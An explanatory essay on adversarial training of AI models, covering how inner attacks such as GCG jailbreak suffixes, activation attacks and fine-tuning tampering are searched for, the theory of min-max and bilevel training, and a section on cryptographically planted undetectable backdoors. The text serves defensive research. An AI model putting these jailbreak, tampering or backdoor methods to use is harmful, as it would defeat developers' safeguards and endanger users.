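# Is the attacker used in AI safety training strong enough to matter?

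## Training a model against an attacker

Adversarial training is a method of making a machine-learning model harder to fool or misuse. During training, a search procedure looks for changes that make the current model behave badly, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to behave well despite them. Much of the early work was on image classifiers, which can misread a photograph after pixel changes that no person would notice. Researchers now apply versions of the method to language models, for instance to keep a chatbot refusing dangerous requests or to stop people retraining a published model for harmful purposes.

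The search for attacks has to run many times during a single training run, so it is nearly always short and approximate. Someone who attacks the finished model doesn't have this limit. A model could therefore learn to resist the short search but remain vulnerable to a longer, more thorough one.

### Loss, gradients and fine-tuning

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An image classifier turns pixels into a score for each possible label. A language model turns text into a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating.

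The loss measures how bad the model's output is on one example. It is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3.

Training lowers the loss by gradient steps. The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss on an example would rise if that weight increased slightly. A gradient step moves all the weights a small distance in the opposite direction, which slightly lowers the loss on that example. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a model that has already been trained, using a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. Refusal training, for instance, is fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals.

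An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and change the input in the direction that increases the loss.

### The inner loop and the outer loop

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the method in what has become its standard form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

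In this formula, L is the loss of a model with weights θ on an example x whose right answer is y. δ is a change to the example, and S is the attack set, which contains all the changes the attacker may make. The max gives the worst-case loss, which is the highest loss any permitted change can cause. The 𝔼 averages that loss over examples drawn from the data D, and the min selects the weights that make the average as low as possible. If the worst-case loss on an example is tiny, no permitted change to that example will fool the model. But this holds only for the true maximum, and a search that stops early returns a lower value.

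In practice, training alternates between two loops. Mądry and colleagues trained one of their networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and let the attacker alter each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each batch, the inner loop froze the weights, started each digit from a random point inside the permitted range, and took 40 gradient steps of size 0.01 to raise the loss. The outer loop then took one gradient step on the weights, using the altered digits with their original labels. The next batch needed a new search because the weights had changed. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation theory, justifies the outer step when the inner search has found the true maximum and the functions are smooth.

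That inner search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and moves the input back into the attack set whenever it leaves. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs less computation because it takes a single step of the largest permitted size.

Text is harder to attack because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to search for a string of tokens that makes the model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. In the version that *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) describes, the string starts as 20 exclamation marks. Each step uses the gradient to shortlist 256 replacement tokens for every position, tries 128 single-token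 swaps from the shortlist, and keeps the one that makes the model most likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". A step therefore takes more computation than 128 runs of the model. It still covers almost none of the attack set because, as *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out, there are vastly more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe.

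In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) put a full GCG attack at 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries for one short string. That is too much computation to repeat for every example in every training round. R2D2, the adversarial training method in *HarmBench* (2024), instead keeps a pool of 180 attack strings and gives eight of them five more GCG steps in each round. Over its 500 rounds, each string gets at most about 110 steps on average. In *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) observe that people generally don't try to solve the inner problem of finding the strongest attack, and stop after a small number of iterations. They also warn that if the resulting attack is far from the strongest one, training on it can push the model's weights in a misleading direction.

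### One loss or two

In the formula above both sides fight over a single quantity, which the attacker raises and the trainer lowers. That is the min-max case. More generally, the attacker may have a goal of its own:

$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{train}}(\theta, \delta^{*}) \quad\text{where}\quad \delta^{*} \text{ minimises } L_{\text{attack}}(\theta, \delta)$$

This is a bilevel problem, with one optimisation nested inside another. It becomes a min-max problem again when the attacker's loss is exactly minus the training loss (Abolfazli, Sharifi and colleagues, 2025, *Perturbed Gradient Descent via Convex Quadratic Approximation for Nonconvex Bilevel Optimization*).

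The distinction affects what counts as a "stronger" attack. In the min-max case, a search that scores better on its own objective also brings the trainer closer to the true worst case, but in the bilevel case it may score better and give the trainer less information.

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey et al., 2023) shows how this can go wrong even for image classifiers. The goal there is a low error rate, but each prediction is either right or wrong, so the error rate gives no useful gradient. Researchers therefore optimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss, which is usually cross-entropy. Suppose a classifier has 1,000 labels and there are two possible attacks. The first gives the right label a probability of 0.0011 and every other label slightly less, so the classifier is still correct even though its cross-entropy is about 6.8. The second gives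 the right label 0.4999 and one wrong label 0.5001, so the classifier is wrong, but its cross-entropy is only 0.7. An attacker that maximises cross-entropy will choose the first attack and miss the error, however long it runs. Robey and colleagues propose that the attacker instead maximise the margin, which is the best wrong label's score minus the right label's score, while the trainer still minimises cross-entropy.

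Much language-model training that is written as a min-max problem is really bilevel, with different objectives for the attacker and the trainer. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) starts from the ideal, in which the attacker tries to raise the probability that the model complies and the trainer tries to lower it. It then describes the usual practice, which is to attack the latest version of the model afresh and fine-tune it to give a prescribed refusal to each attacked prompt. If the attack is GCG, the inner loop raises the probability of "Sure, here is", while the outer loop raises the probability of a particular refusal. These goals conflict but are not exact opposites. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) does include a true min-max problem in its method. The loss is the log-probability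 of a harmful answer minus that of a refusal, which the inner loop raises and the outer loop lowers.

### Where the attacker can act

The change δ need not be a change to the input. It can fall in any of three places.

The obvious place to attack a model is its input, which is pixels for a classifier and text for a chatbot. An ordinary user of a hosted chatbot can change only the input. R2D2 is a safety example, since it trains a model to keep refusing harmful requests when a GCG string follows them.

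Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes between input and output. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used attacks on activations to remove backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on bad behaviour. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has little idea what text to search for. Their inner loop therefore uses PGD to find small shifts in the activations that bring out the unwanted behaviour, and their outer loop trains the model to behave properly despite the shifts. The attack aims for a specific bad answer, whereas earlier work only pushed the model away from the good one. It also takes little compute, because activations are continuous and gradients apply to them directly. Against jailbreaks, the method took over 700 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2.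 Chatbot users can't shift activations, so the attack is a substitute for text attacks that nobody has found yet, and experiments are needed to show how good a substitute it is.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can attack the model by fine-tuning it. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to stop such attacks from recovering hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and hacking. The inner attack is a short fine-tuning run meant to restore this knowledge, and the outer loop looks for starting weights from which that run fails. This is clearly a bilevel problem, because the outer loss differs from the attacker's by design. It is also a pressing problem, because *TamperBench* (2026) reports that for each of the 21 models tested, at least one tampering attack made the model far more harmful while largely preserving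 its abilities.

### Three gaps

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to refuse to explain how to pick a neighbour's lock. The attack set contains ten permitted rewordings of the request, and the inner attack has time to try three. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the chatbot refuses. All the numbers are invented.

| What someone sends | Loss | Chance of refusal |
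|---|---|---|
| The worst of the three rewordings that the inner attack tried | 0.4 | 67% |
| The worst of all ten permitted rewordings | 0.9 | 41% |
| A translation of the request, which the attack set leaves out | 1.5 | 22% |
| A request of a kind that training never included | 2.0 | 14% |

The developer sees only one of these losses in the training log, the 0.4 that the inner attack reached. The *search gap* is the worst-case loss within the attack set minus the loss that the inner attack reached, here 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. The *attack-set gap* is the extra loss that a real attacker can cause by using attacks outside the set, here 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6. The *coverage gap* is the extra loss that comes from training on too few kinds of request, however thoroughly the inner loop attacked each one. Subtracting 0.9 from 2.0 suggests a coverage gap of 1.1, but those losses come from two different requests.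 A strict measure would take the average worst-case loss over everything people might ask and subtract the average over the requests in the training data.

Hu and colleagues make a similar distinction between error in the inner search and error in covering the data, and they count translations and past-tense rewrites as failures of coverage. But a translation can be seen as either a new request or a change to an old one. If the original request was in training, it is more useful to treat the translation as a change and count it towards the attack-set gap, because the fix is to let the inner attack translate requests. If that kind of request was never in training, the fix is to train on different data, and trying the other seven rewordings fixes neither problem.

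Training can succeed even when the search gap is large. All ten rewordings pass through the same weights, so a gradient step on the one with loss 0.4 may also lower the loss on the one at 0.9. The size of the gap doesn't show whether this happens, so the finished model has to be tested.

### Attack success rates and the two tests

Researchers usually measure a classifier's *robust accuracy*, the share of test inputs that it still gets right under a stated attack. For language models, they measure the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer.

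Robust accuracy and attack success rate both describe a model together with a particular attack. With the same weights, Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network had a robust accuracy of 95.6% against FGSM, 93.2% against 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts. Robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on how robust the model is, and attack success rate is a lower bound on how vulnerable it is, because a better attack might find more failures. These bounds can be very far from the true values. For one model that Hu and colleagues tested, GCG succeeded on 4% of requests, while at least one of the five attacks they tried succeeded on 88%. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and achieved rates above 90% against most of them.

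The lower bound assumes that the successes were counted correctly. An automatic judge usually decides whether an answer was harmful, and Sheshadri and colleagues estimated from manual checks that in some cases most of the "successes" their judge recorded may have been false alarms. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) adds that success rates from different studies are often not comparable, because they depend on the judge, how many tries each request gets and how the tries are combined.

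With those cautions, an inner attack can be "strong enough to matter" in two senses, and each has its own test.

1. Would a stronger inner attack have produced a different model? The clean way to find out is to train two copies that differ only in the strength of the inner search, then attack both in the same way.
2. Does the model hold against attackers who were not in training? These include people who search harder within the attack set and people who ignore its limits.

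Image classifiers have given both answers to the question about a stronger inner attack. When Mądry and colleagues trained with one-step FGSM and a large attack set, the networks had no resistance to PGD, so moving to the stronger attack changed everything. Once they were using PGD, the loss levelled off after a few steps and 100,000 random restarts ended at much the same value, which suggests that a longer search of that type would have added little. (Gradient masking, where a model's gradients stop pointing to weaknesses that are still there, can make a search level off too.)

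R2D2 shows why the test against outside attackers is also needed. It greatly improved resistance to GCG, the attack used in its training, but helped less against methods unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request. If a longer GCG search during training would have produced much the same model, then extra computing power for the inner loop is wasted, and the money should go to a wider set of attacks or more varied requests.

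## What min-max theory guarantees for an imperfect attack

Training a model twice to see whether a stronger inner attack matters is expensive, so it would help to know in advance how good the attack has to be. Optimisation theory gives part of the answer. Its results concern the worst-case loss as a function of the weights alone:

$$\varphi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,\delta)$$

This formula is for one example with a fixed label, so the notation omits both. The trainer wants to lower φ but never observes it. The inner loop returns a single attack, and the outer loop takes a gradient step on the loss under that attack. It is not obvious that this step also lowers φ, even when the inner attack is perfect.

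### Danskin's theorem and the problem of ties

Danskin's theorem, from 1966, gives the slope of φ. It requires a compact attack set (for pixel changes, one that is closed and bounded) and a loss whose gradient with respect to the weights exists everywhere and varies continuously. If the weights then move in a direction h, the worst-case loss changes at the rate

$$\varphi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta\in S^{*}(\theta)} h\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\delta)$$

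where S*(θ) contains every attack that attains the maximum at θ. If there is only one such attack, the gradient of φ is just the gradient of the loss with that attack held fixed. The trainer can ignore how the attack would change in response to the new weights, and can treat the attacked example as ordinary training data.

Mądry and colleagues argued for a broader corollary, that a small step against the gradient at any exact worst case lowers φ if the gradient isn't zero, even when several attacks tie for worst. They called this gradient h, showed that φ rises in the direction h at a rate of at least ‖h‖², and concluded that φ must fall in the opposite direction. That would follow if φ were smooth, but φ can have a kink where two attacks tie, and a function can rise in both directions from a kink, as |x| does at zero.

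*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) refuted the corollary with a counterexample. The problem appears even in a model with two weights, a and b, and two possible attacks. The first attack gives a loss of 2a + b and the second gives −a + b. At a = 0 the losses are equal, so both attacks are exact worst cases. The gradients of the two losses are (2, 1) and (−1, 1). The table shows how the losses change when the trainer takes a step of size t from a point where a = 0.

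| Step | First loss | Second loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the first gradient: a falls by 2t, b falls by t | −5t | +t | +t |
| Against the second gradient: a rises by t, b falls by t | +t | −2t | +t |
| Lower b alone by t | −t | −t | −t |

Whichever of the two attacks the inner loop returns, a gradient step to reduce its loss increases the worst-case loss. A smaller learning rate only shrinks the increase, which is proportional to the step size. Some direction lowers both losses, but it can't be found from either attack alone.

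As a remedy, Latorre and colleagues propose Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which collects several attacks on the same example and looks for the best weighted mixture of their gradients. In the two-weight model, one third of the first gradient plus two thirds of the second gives (0, 1), so the trainer lowers b and leaves a unchanged. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a version for text models that mixes gradients from a finite collection of attacked texts.

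It is less clear how much this matters in practice. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, Latorre and colleagues found that DDi raised robustness faster than PGD early in training and was more stable. But these networks had smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, a common step that rescales activations using the statistics of each batch. Most image classifiers use batch normalisation and ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. On networks with both, ordinary PGD training did better than DDi, and Latorre and colleagues report that current theory can't explain why.

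The two-weight model shows how ordinary training can still make progress despite the flaw. Suppose the inner loop returns the first attack at the tie. The trainer steps against that attack's gradient, (2, 1), and the worst-case loss rises by t. The second attack is now the worse one, so the next two steps go against its gradient, (−1, 1). After those three steps, a is back at zero and b has fallen by 3t, so both losses are 3t lower than at the start.

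Near-ties probably aren't rare, even though exact ties may be. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD on the same image, it found attacks that were far apart and nearly at right angles to each other but had very similar losses. Volkan Cevher, a co-author of the DDi paper, shows the same pattern in his lecture slides. Training also tends to create ties, since lowering the highest loss eventually brings it level with the next highest. With a near-tie, the corollary is correct only for small steps. If the first loss in the example starts 0.06 above the second, a step against its gradient lowers the worst case only while t is below 0.06, because beyond that the second loss exceeds the original maximum.

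### When the search misses the worst case

The analysis so far assumed a perfect inner attack. Now let a = 1, so that the losses are 2 + b and −1 + b, and suppose the search is too weak to find the first attack. The trainer steps against (−1, 1), the gradient of the second attack's loss. The logged training loss falls by 2t, while the true worst-case loss rises by t. This repeats at every step until the search finds the first attack.

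A suboptimal attack can also stall training. Danskin's theorem and its extension to non-smooth functions both require at least one optimal attack, and Liang and colleagues describe a case where a suboptimal attack gives a gradient of exactly zero. The weights then stop moving even though some step would lower φ.

Mądry and colleagues knew that PGD finds only local maxima, which are attacks that no small adjustment would improve. They suggested applying Danskin's theorem to a smaller set of attacks in which the local maximum is the global one. This supports only the weaker claim that the outer step makes progress against an attacker confined to that smaller set. In the example above, training makes progress against the second attack, but the first attack is outside the smaller set.

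### A bound for attacks that come close

Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2020), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, proved a guarantee for the case where, at every outer step, the inner loop returns an attack whose loss is within ε of the worst case. In the terms used here, the search gap never exceeds ε.

Their theorem requires a way to measure progress on a function with kinks. The usual measure is the size of the gradient, which shrinks to zero as training approaches the minimum of a smooth function. Lin, Jin and Jordan (2020) note in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* that this doesn't work for |x|. Its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so the gradient is as large very close to the minimum as it is far away.

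The Moreau envelope solves this by rounding off the kinks. For each θ, it takes the lowest value that φ can reach nearby, with a penalty for distance:

$$\varphi_{1/2\ell}(\theta)=\min_{\theta'}\Big[\varphi(\theta')+\ell\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert^{2}\Big]$$

The smoothness constant ℓ limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change. When ℓ is 10, the envelope of |x| is 10x² near zero, so its slope at x = 0.01 is 0.2, compared with 1 for |x|, and falls to zero at the minimum. A small envelope gradient means that θ is close to a point where φ is almost flat, meaning that at least one of the slopes meeting there is small.

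The theorem covers T + 1 outer steps of size γ/√(T+1), starting from weights θ₀, for a loss that is ℓ-smooth and never steeper than G. If the trainer picks one of the visited weight settings at random and calls it θ̄, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla\varphi_{1/2\ell}(\bar\theta)\rVert^{2}\;\le\;\frac{2\big(\varphi_{1/2\ell}(\theta_0)-\min\varphi+\ell G^{2}\gamma^{2}\big)}{\gamma\sqrt{T+1}}\;+\;4\ell\varepsilon$$

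The first term halves each time the number of training steps quadruples. The second depends only on the smoothness and the quality of the attack, so more outer training does not reduce it.

For example, suppose the smoothness is 10 and the attack always comes within 0.05 of the maximum. The floor is then 4 × 10 × 0.05 = 2. If G is 10, γ is 0.07, and the starting value is 5 above the minimum, the first term is about 2.8 after 10,000 steps and about 0.28 after a million. The bound on the squared gradient therefore falls from 4.8 to 2.3, and it can never go below 2. Since the floor applies to the square, the gradient itself could still be about 1.4. Reducing that tenfold would require the attack to come within 0.0005 of the maximum, a hundred times closer. With the search gap of 0.5 from the lock-picking example, the floor would be 20.

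The floor limits what the theorem can guarantee, but actual training may do better, since an attack that falls short by 0.05 might still have almost the same gradient as the worst one. Even with an exact attack (ε = 0), a step at a tie can raise the worst-case loss. The theorem allows for such misleading steps because its bound concerns the average over the whole run.

In practice, nobody knows ε, because measuring it would require the true maximum, which the search failed to find. Getting the same loss each time the search is restarted is some evidence that ε is small, but Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that their 100,000 restarts don't rule out isolated attacks with a much higher loss. The measure of inner convergence from Wang and colleagues (2019), covered with the experiments on attack strength, shows how close a search is to settling but not how far its loss is below the true maximum.

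The theorem also doesn't guarantee a low final loss, because a flat point of φ can have a high loss. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks ended up giving every image the same label, although ordinary training made the same networks accurate. No attack can change such a network's answer, so a better search would find little, but the network is useless. Their much larger CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly but only 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. They concluded that robustness requires a network with enough capacity as well as a strong attack.

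Jin and colleagues state the theorem for continuous attacks on a smooth loss. ReLU networks aren't smooth, so no finite ℓ applies to them. For discrete text, a similar bound should hold over a finite list of token strings, because the argument behind the bound uses smoothness only in the weights. But there is no known reason to expect a small ε from a search such as GCG, which tries a tiny fraction of the strings. The theorem also assumes that attacker and trainer share a single loss, which excludes the truncated inner loops over weights in the next section.

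Lin and colleagues study a much easier case, in which the loss is concave in the attack and so has no separate peaks. Any local maximum is then the global one, and an efficient search can make ε as small as the trainer likes. They prove that alternating gradient steps reach an approximately flat point of φ, and they call adversarial training of neural networks a typical application. That example seems wrong for the usual version of the problem, because Mądry and colleagues describe the inner problem as highly non-concave, and the separated attacks they found are direct evidence of many peaks.

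### How many inner steps per outer step

A less demanding target is a solution that is optimal only against small changes. Jin and colleagues define a *local min-max point* as a pair of weights and attack that meets two conditions. First, no small change to the attack raises the loss. Second, if the trainer changes the weights slightly, the attacker can adjust the attack slightly to bring the loss back to at least its old value. The attacker's adjustment must shrink to zero as the trainer's change does.

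It makes a large difference whether the attacker can respond to the trainer's move. Suppose the loss is −x² + 5xy − y², where the trainer chooses x to lower it and the attacker chooses y to raise it. At x = 0 and y = 0 the loss is zero. If the attacker stayed at y = 0, the trainer could lower the loss by changing x in either direction, and x = 0.1 would give −0.01. But the attacker can then respond with y = 0.25, raising the loss to about 0.05. The trainer should therefore stay at x = 0, and the origin is a local min-max point.

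Whether training settles at such a point depends on how fast the attacker moves compared with the trainer. Jin and colleagues analysed gradient descent ascent, which keeps one attack throughout training and simultaneously moves the attack uphill and the weights downhill. The attack's step size is γ times the weights' (this γ is unrelated to the one in the bound). With small steps, this amounts to γ inner steps per outer step. They proved that as γ grows without limit, the points where the procedure can stably settle become exactly the local min-max points, except in degenerate cases where the loss has no curvature in some direction of the attack.

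In the example above, the origin is stable for any ratio above 1, but no ratio works for every loss. For any fixed γ, there is a loss with a local min-max point where the procedure won't settle, and another where it settles at a point that isn't optimal for either order of play. This result supports running more inner steps per outer step, but doesn't give the number needed for a particular network. It fits R2D2 better than the method of Mądry and colleagues, because R2D2 resembles the procedure in keeping its attack strings from one round to the next, whereas their method starts each search afresh.

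Even an unlimited ratio guarantees only a local solution, and the best solution overall can be somewhere else. Jin and colleagues give the example of the loss 0.2xy − cos y, with y confined to a range around zero. The trainer's best choice is x = 0, where the attacker has two equally good replies, y = π and y = −π, and this tie creates another kink. The gradient with respect to x is about 0.63 under one reply and −0.63 under the other, so a procedure that stops only when the gradient is zero would never stop there.

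In November 2026, *Beyond Second-Order Stationarity* (Hu and Simchi-Levi) partly answered a question Chae and colleagues had posed in 2023, whether any gradient method converges only to local min-max points. Earlier methods could end at points that pass the usual derivative tests even though the attacker still has a better move nearby. To check for such moves directly, Hu and Simchi-Levi's algorithm tries a random nearby attack after each gradient step and adopts it if it raises the loss by more than a margin that shrinks as the procedure settles. If the algorithm fails to make progress, it restarts with different settings, at first near the current point and later from points across the whole space.

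The method provably converges to any local min-max point that is non-degenerate and where the attacker's reply is at most proportional to the trainer's move, provided it starts close enough. If every flat point of the loss is non-degenerate and at least one such min-max point exists, the method reaches one from almost any start with probability 1. The proof requires a loss with continuous, bounded second derivatives and an unbounded attack set. Ordinary adversarial training meets neither condition, since it uses ReLU networks and a bounded attack set. The method's random check also looks only nearby, so it can miss a much stronger attack farther away.

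### An attacker with the wrong objective

So far, a higher loss has always meant a better attack. Robey and colleagues question that assumption for classifiers, where the aim is to cause errors and cross-entropy is only a surrogate. Their argument rests on an inequality. Count an error as 1 and a correct answer as 0. A suitably scaled cross-entropy is never below that count:

$$\text{error}(\theta,\delta)\;\le\;\text{surrogate loss}(\theta,\delta)$$

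This is what a trainer needs, because lowering an upper limit on errors eventually forces the errors down too. It doesn't help an attacker in the same way, since raising the limit doesn't necessarily produce more errors. As in the earlier 1,000-label example, an inner loop can solve its own problem exactly, with a search gap of zero, and still cause no error.

If the worst-case cross-entropy on an image is below 0.69, no permitted attack can cause an error there, because a classifier that gives the wrong answer must have given the right label a probability of at most one half, which means a cross-entropy of at least 0.69. Robey and colleagues conclude that training on the surrogate voids all guarantees of robustness, which is too strong if the final loss is low. Their objection applies to images whose worst-case loss stays above 0.69, and only when there are at least three labels. With two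 labels, raising the cross-entropy is the same as raising the wrong label's lead.

In BETA (short for "best targeted attack"), the attacker maximises the margin, which is the wrong label's lead over the right one, while the trainer still uses cross-entropy. The attacker runs a separate search for each wrong label and keeps the attack with the largest margin. The attack causes an error if that margin is positive, and no permitted attack can cause one if the true maximum is zero or below. This restores the link between a successful search and an actual mistake, although each search can still stop short of its maximum.

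Robey and colleagues compared BETA with PGD on CIFAR-10, using 10 inner steps for both, and tested the best version saved during training and the last one. Against 40 steps of PGD, the PGD-trained network's robust accuracy fell from 45.9% at its best to 39.5% at the end, while the BETA-trained network's went from 45.2% to 45.0%. Against APGD, a stronger variant of PGD, the PGD-trained network fell from 44.4% to 42.6%, and the BETA-trained network went from 44.3% to 44.1%. Changing the attacker's objective thus prevented the late decline known as robust overfitting, but at this number of steps it didn't improve the best result, so a developer who saves the best version during training would gain little.

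BETA also worked well as a test of finished models. On nine leading robust classifiers, 30 steps of BETA gave robust accuracies that differed from AutoAttack's by only 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points. AutoAttack is a set of four attacks that runs for 100 steps with five restarts. However, an existing targeted version of APGD did equally well or slightly better than BETA with the same 30 steps. The results are therefore stronger evidence for attacking one wrong label at a time than for BETA in particular.

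The number of searches is a serious obstacle for language models. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong labels per image, but a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens at each position, and no single token makes an answer harmful. The mismatch between objectives also remains, because a GCG string can fully succeed at making the model write "Sure, here is" and the model can still continue with something harmless. A smaller ε on that objective is therefore weak evidence of how close the attack came to a harmful answer.

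### Why nobody can simply compute the worst case

An exact inner search would remove most of these difficulties, but it is computationally hard. Jin and colleagues note that finding a global min-max solution is NP-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that the inner problem is hard by itself for ReLU networks. They constructed a network from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false conditions, each involving three variables, can all hold at once. The network's inputs represent the variables, and its ReLU units count how many conditions hold, so finding the input with the highest output solves the 3-SAT problem.

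The construction is a proof and depends on no unproved assumption. Concluding that no fast exact method exists also requires assuming that P differs from NP, which no one had proved or disproved by early December 2026. A stronger conclusion, that exact search takes exponential time on some networks, used to follow from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the hypothesis that 3-SAT needs exponential time. It lost that support in October 2026, when OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The refutation doesn't provide a fast exact search, and NP-hardness still stands. But NP-hardness concerns the hardest networks anyone could construct, and trained networks may be easier.

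Mądry and colleagues compare their attacker to the ones in cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can break it. If real attackers also rely on gradients, a model that resists the best gradient search may be safe enough, even if a more damaging attack exists that nobody can find.

This reasoning fails if one attacker knows something that the others don't. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a dishonest contractor who trains a classifier for a client. In their first construction, the contractor adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Anyone with the key can slightly alter an input to carry a valid signature, and the classifier then gives whatever answer the contractor wants. Without the key, finding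 even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the honest one would require forging a signature. Every efficient search that relies on querying the model will therefore miss the backdoor, however many times it restarts, so the search gap can be large without showing in the results.

The first construction assumes that secure digital signatures exist, a stronger assumption than P differing from NP. It hides the backdoor from people who can only query the model, but someone who can read the weights might notice the signature check. The second construction's backdoor stays hidden even from someone who inspects the weights and training data, but it applies only to a simple kind of model that fits a linear rule to random features. It assumes the hardness of a problem about noisy measurements that is related to the geometry of high-dimensional lattices. Both assumptions remain unproved,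 and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't overturn either, because each requires only that no polynomial-time attack exists. Both backdoors are planted deliberately, and Goldwasser and colleagues don't show that ordinary training produces anything like them.

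## What bilevel theory says when the attacker retrains the model

An inner loop that simulates someone fine-tuning a published model is itself a training run. This makes the problem bilevel, so the min-max error floor doesn't apply, and the guarantees for bilevel problems need stronger assumptions.

### The K-step objective

The inner loop starts from a copy of the released weights θ and takes K gradient steps to lower the harmful loss, which is low when the model readily gives harmful answers:

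$$w_0=\theta,\qquad w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(w_t)$$

Here η is the attacker's learning rate. The outer loop looks for starting weights that are useful before the attack and safe after it:

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{keep}}(\theta)+\lambda\,R\big(w_K(\theta)\big)$$

L_keep is the loss on ordinary tasks and on refusing harmful requests. R is a penalty that is large when the attacked model is both harmful and capable, and λ sets its weight. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveyed fifteen defences and found six that simulate a future attack in roughly this way. Booster, for example, simulates one harmful step, and TAR simulates a longer run.

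The attack set now consists of training recipes, each with its own data, optimiser, learning rate and number of steps. The developer must commit to a defence before releasing the model, and the attacker then picks a recipe.

### Longer attacks and faster attacks

A model with a single weight w shows how much the attacker's training recipe matters. Let the harmful loss be ½c(w − w*)², where w* is the attacker's target and c is the curvature, or how quickly the slope changes. Each gradient step with learning rate η multiplies w − w* by 1 − ηc.

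| Learning rate × curvature | Steps | Distance left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 64 | 53% |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.004% |
| 0.1 | 64 | 0.1% |

A developer who simulates only the 64-step attack at the lower learning rate would see the attacker get about halfway to its target. The same attacker nearly reaches the target if it trains for longer, or if it raises the learning rate tenfold and still stops at 64 steps. Training and testing therefore have to vary both the length and the settings of the attack.

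### Three ways to compute the outer gradient

To improve θ, the outer loop needs to know how the attacked weights would change if the starting weights did. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta R(w_K)=(I-\eta H_0)(I-\eta H_1)\cdots(I-\eta H_{K-1})\,\nabla R(w_K)$$

where H_t is the Hessian of the harmful loss at step t, the matrix of second derivatives that describes curvature in every direction. In the one-weight model, the product of brackets is just the fraction of the distance left.

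Unrolling computes this gradient exactly by differentiating backwards through all K steps. It doesn't have to build the Hessians, but it needs the weights from every step. *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* (Shaban, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) shows that time and memory both grow in proportion to K. One copy of an 8-billion-weight model takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 64 steps need about 1 terabyte and 1,000 steps need about 16 terabytes. Storing only every √K-th copy and recomputing the rest reduces memory to roughly 130 gigabytes for 64 steps and 500 gigabytes for 1,000, but doubles the computing time.

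The implicit function theorem avoids storing the path by assuming that the attacker has reached a minimum. At a minimum the gradient is zero, and differentiating that condition shows how the minimum moves when θ does. In this problem, however, θ is only the starting point. If the harmful loss has a single minimum, moving the start doesn't move the minimum, and the outer gradient is zero. *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients* (2019) therefore adds a penalty of (μ/2)‖w − θ‖² to the inner loss, which ties the result to the starting weights. The derivative of the final weights then becomes

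$$\frac{dw}{d\theta}=\Big(I+\tfrac{1}{\mu}H\Big)^{-1}$$

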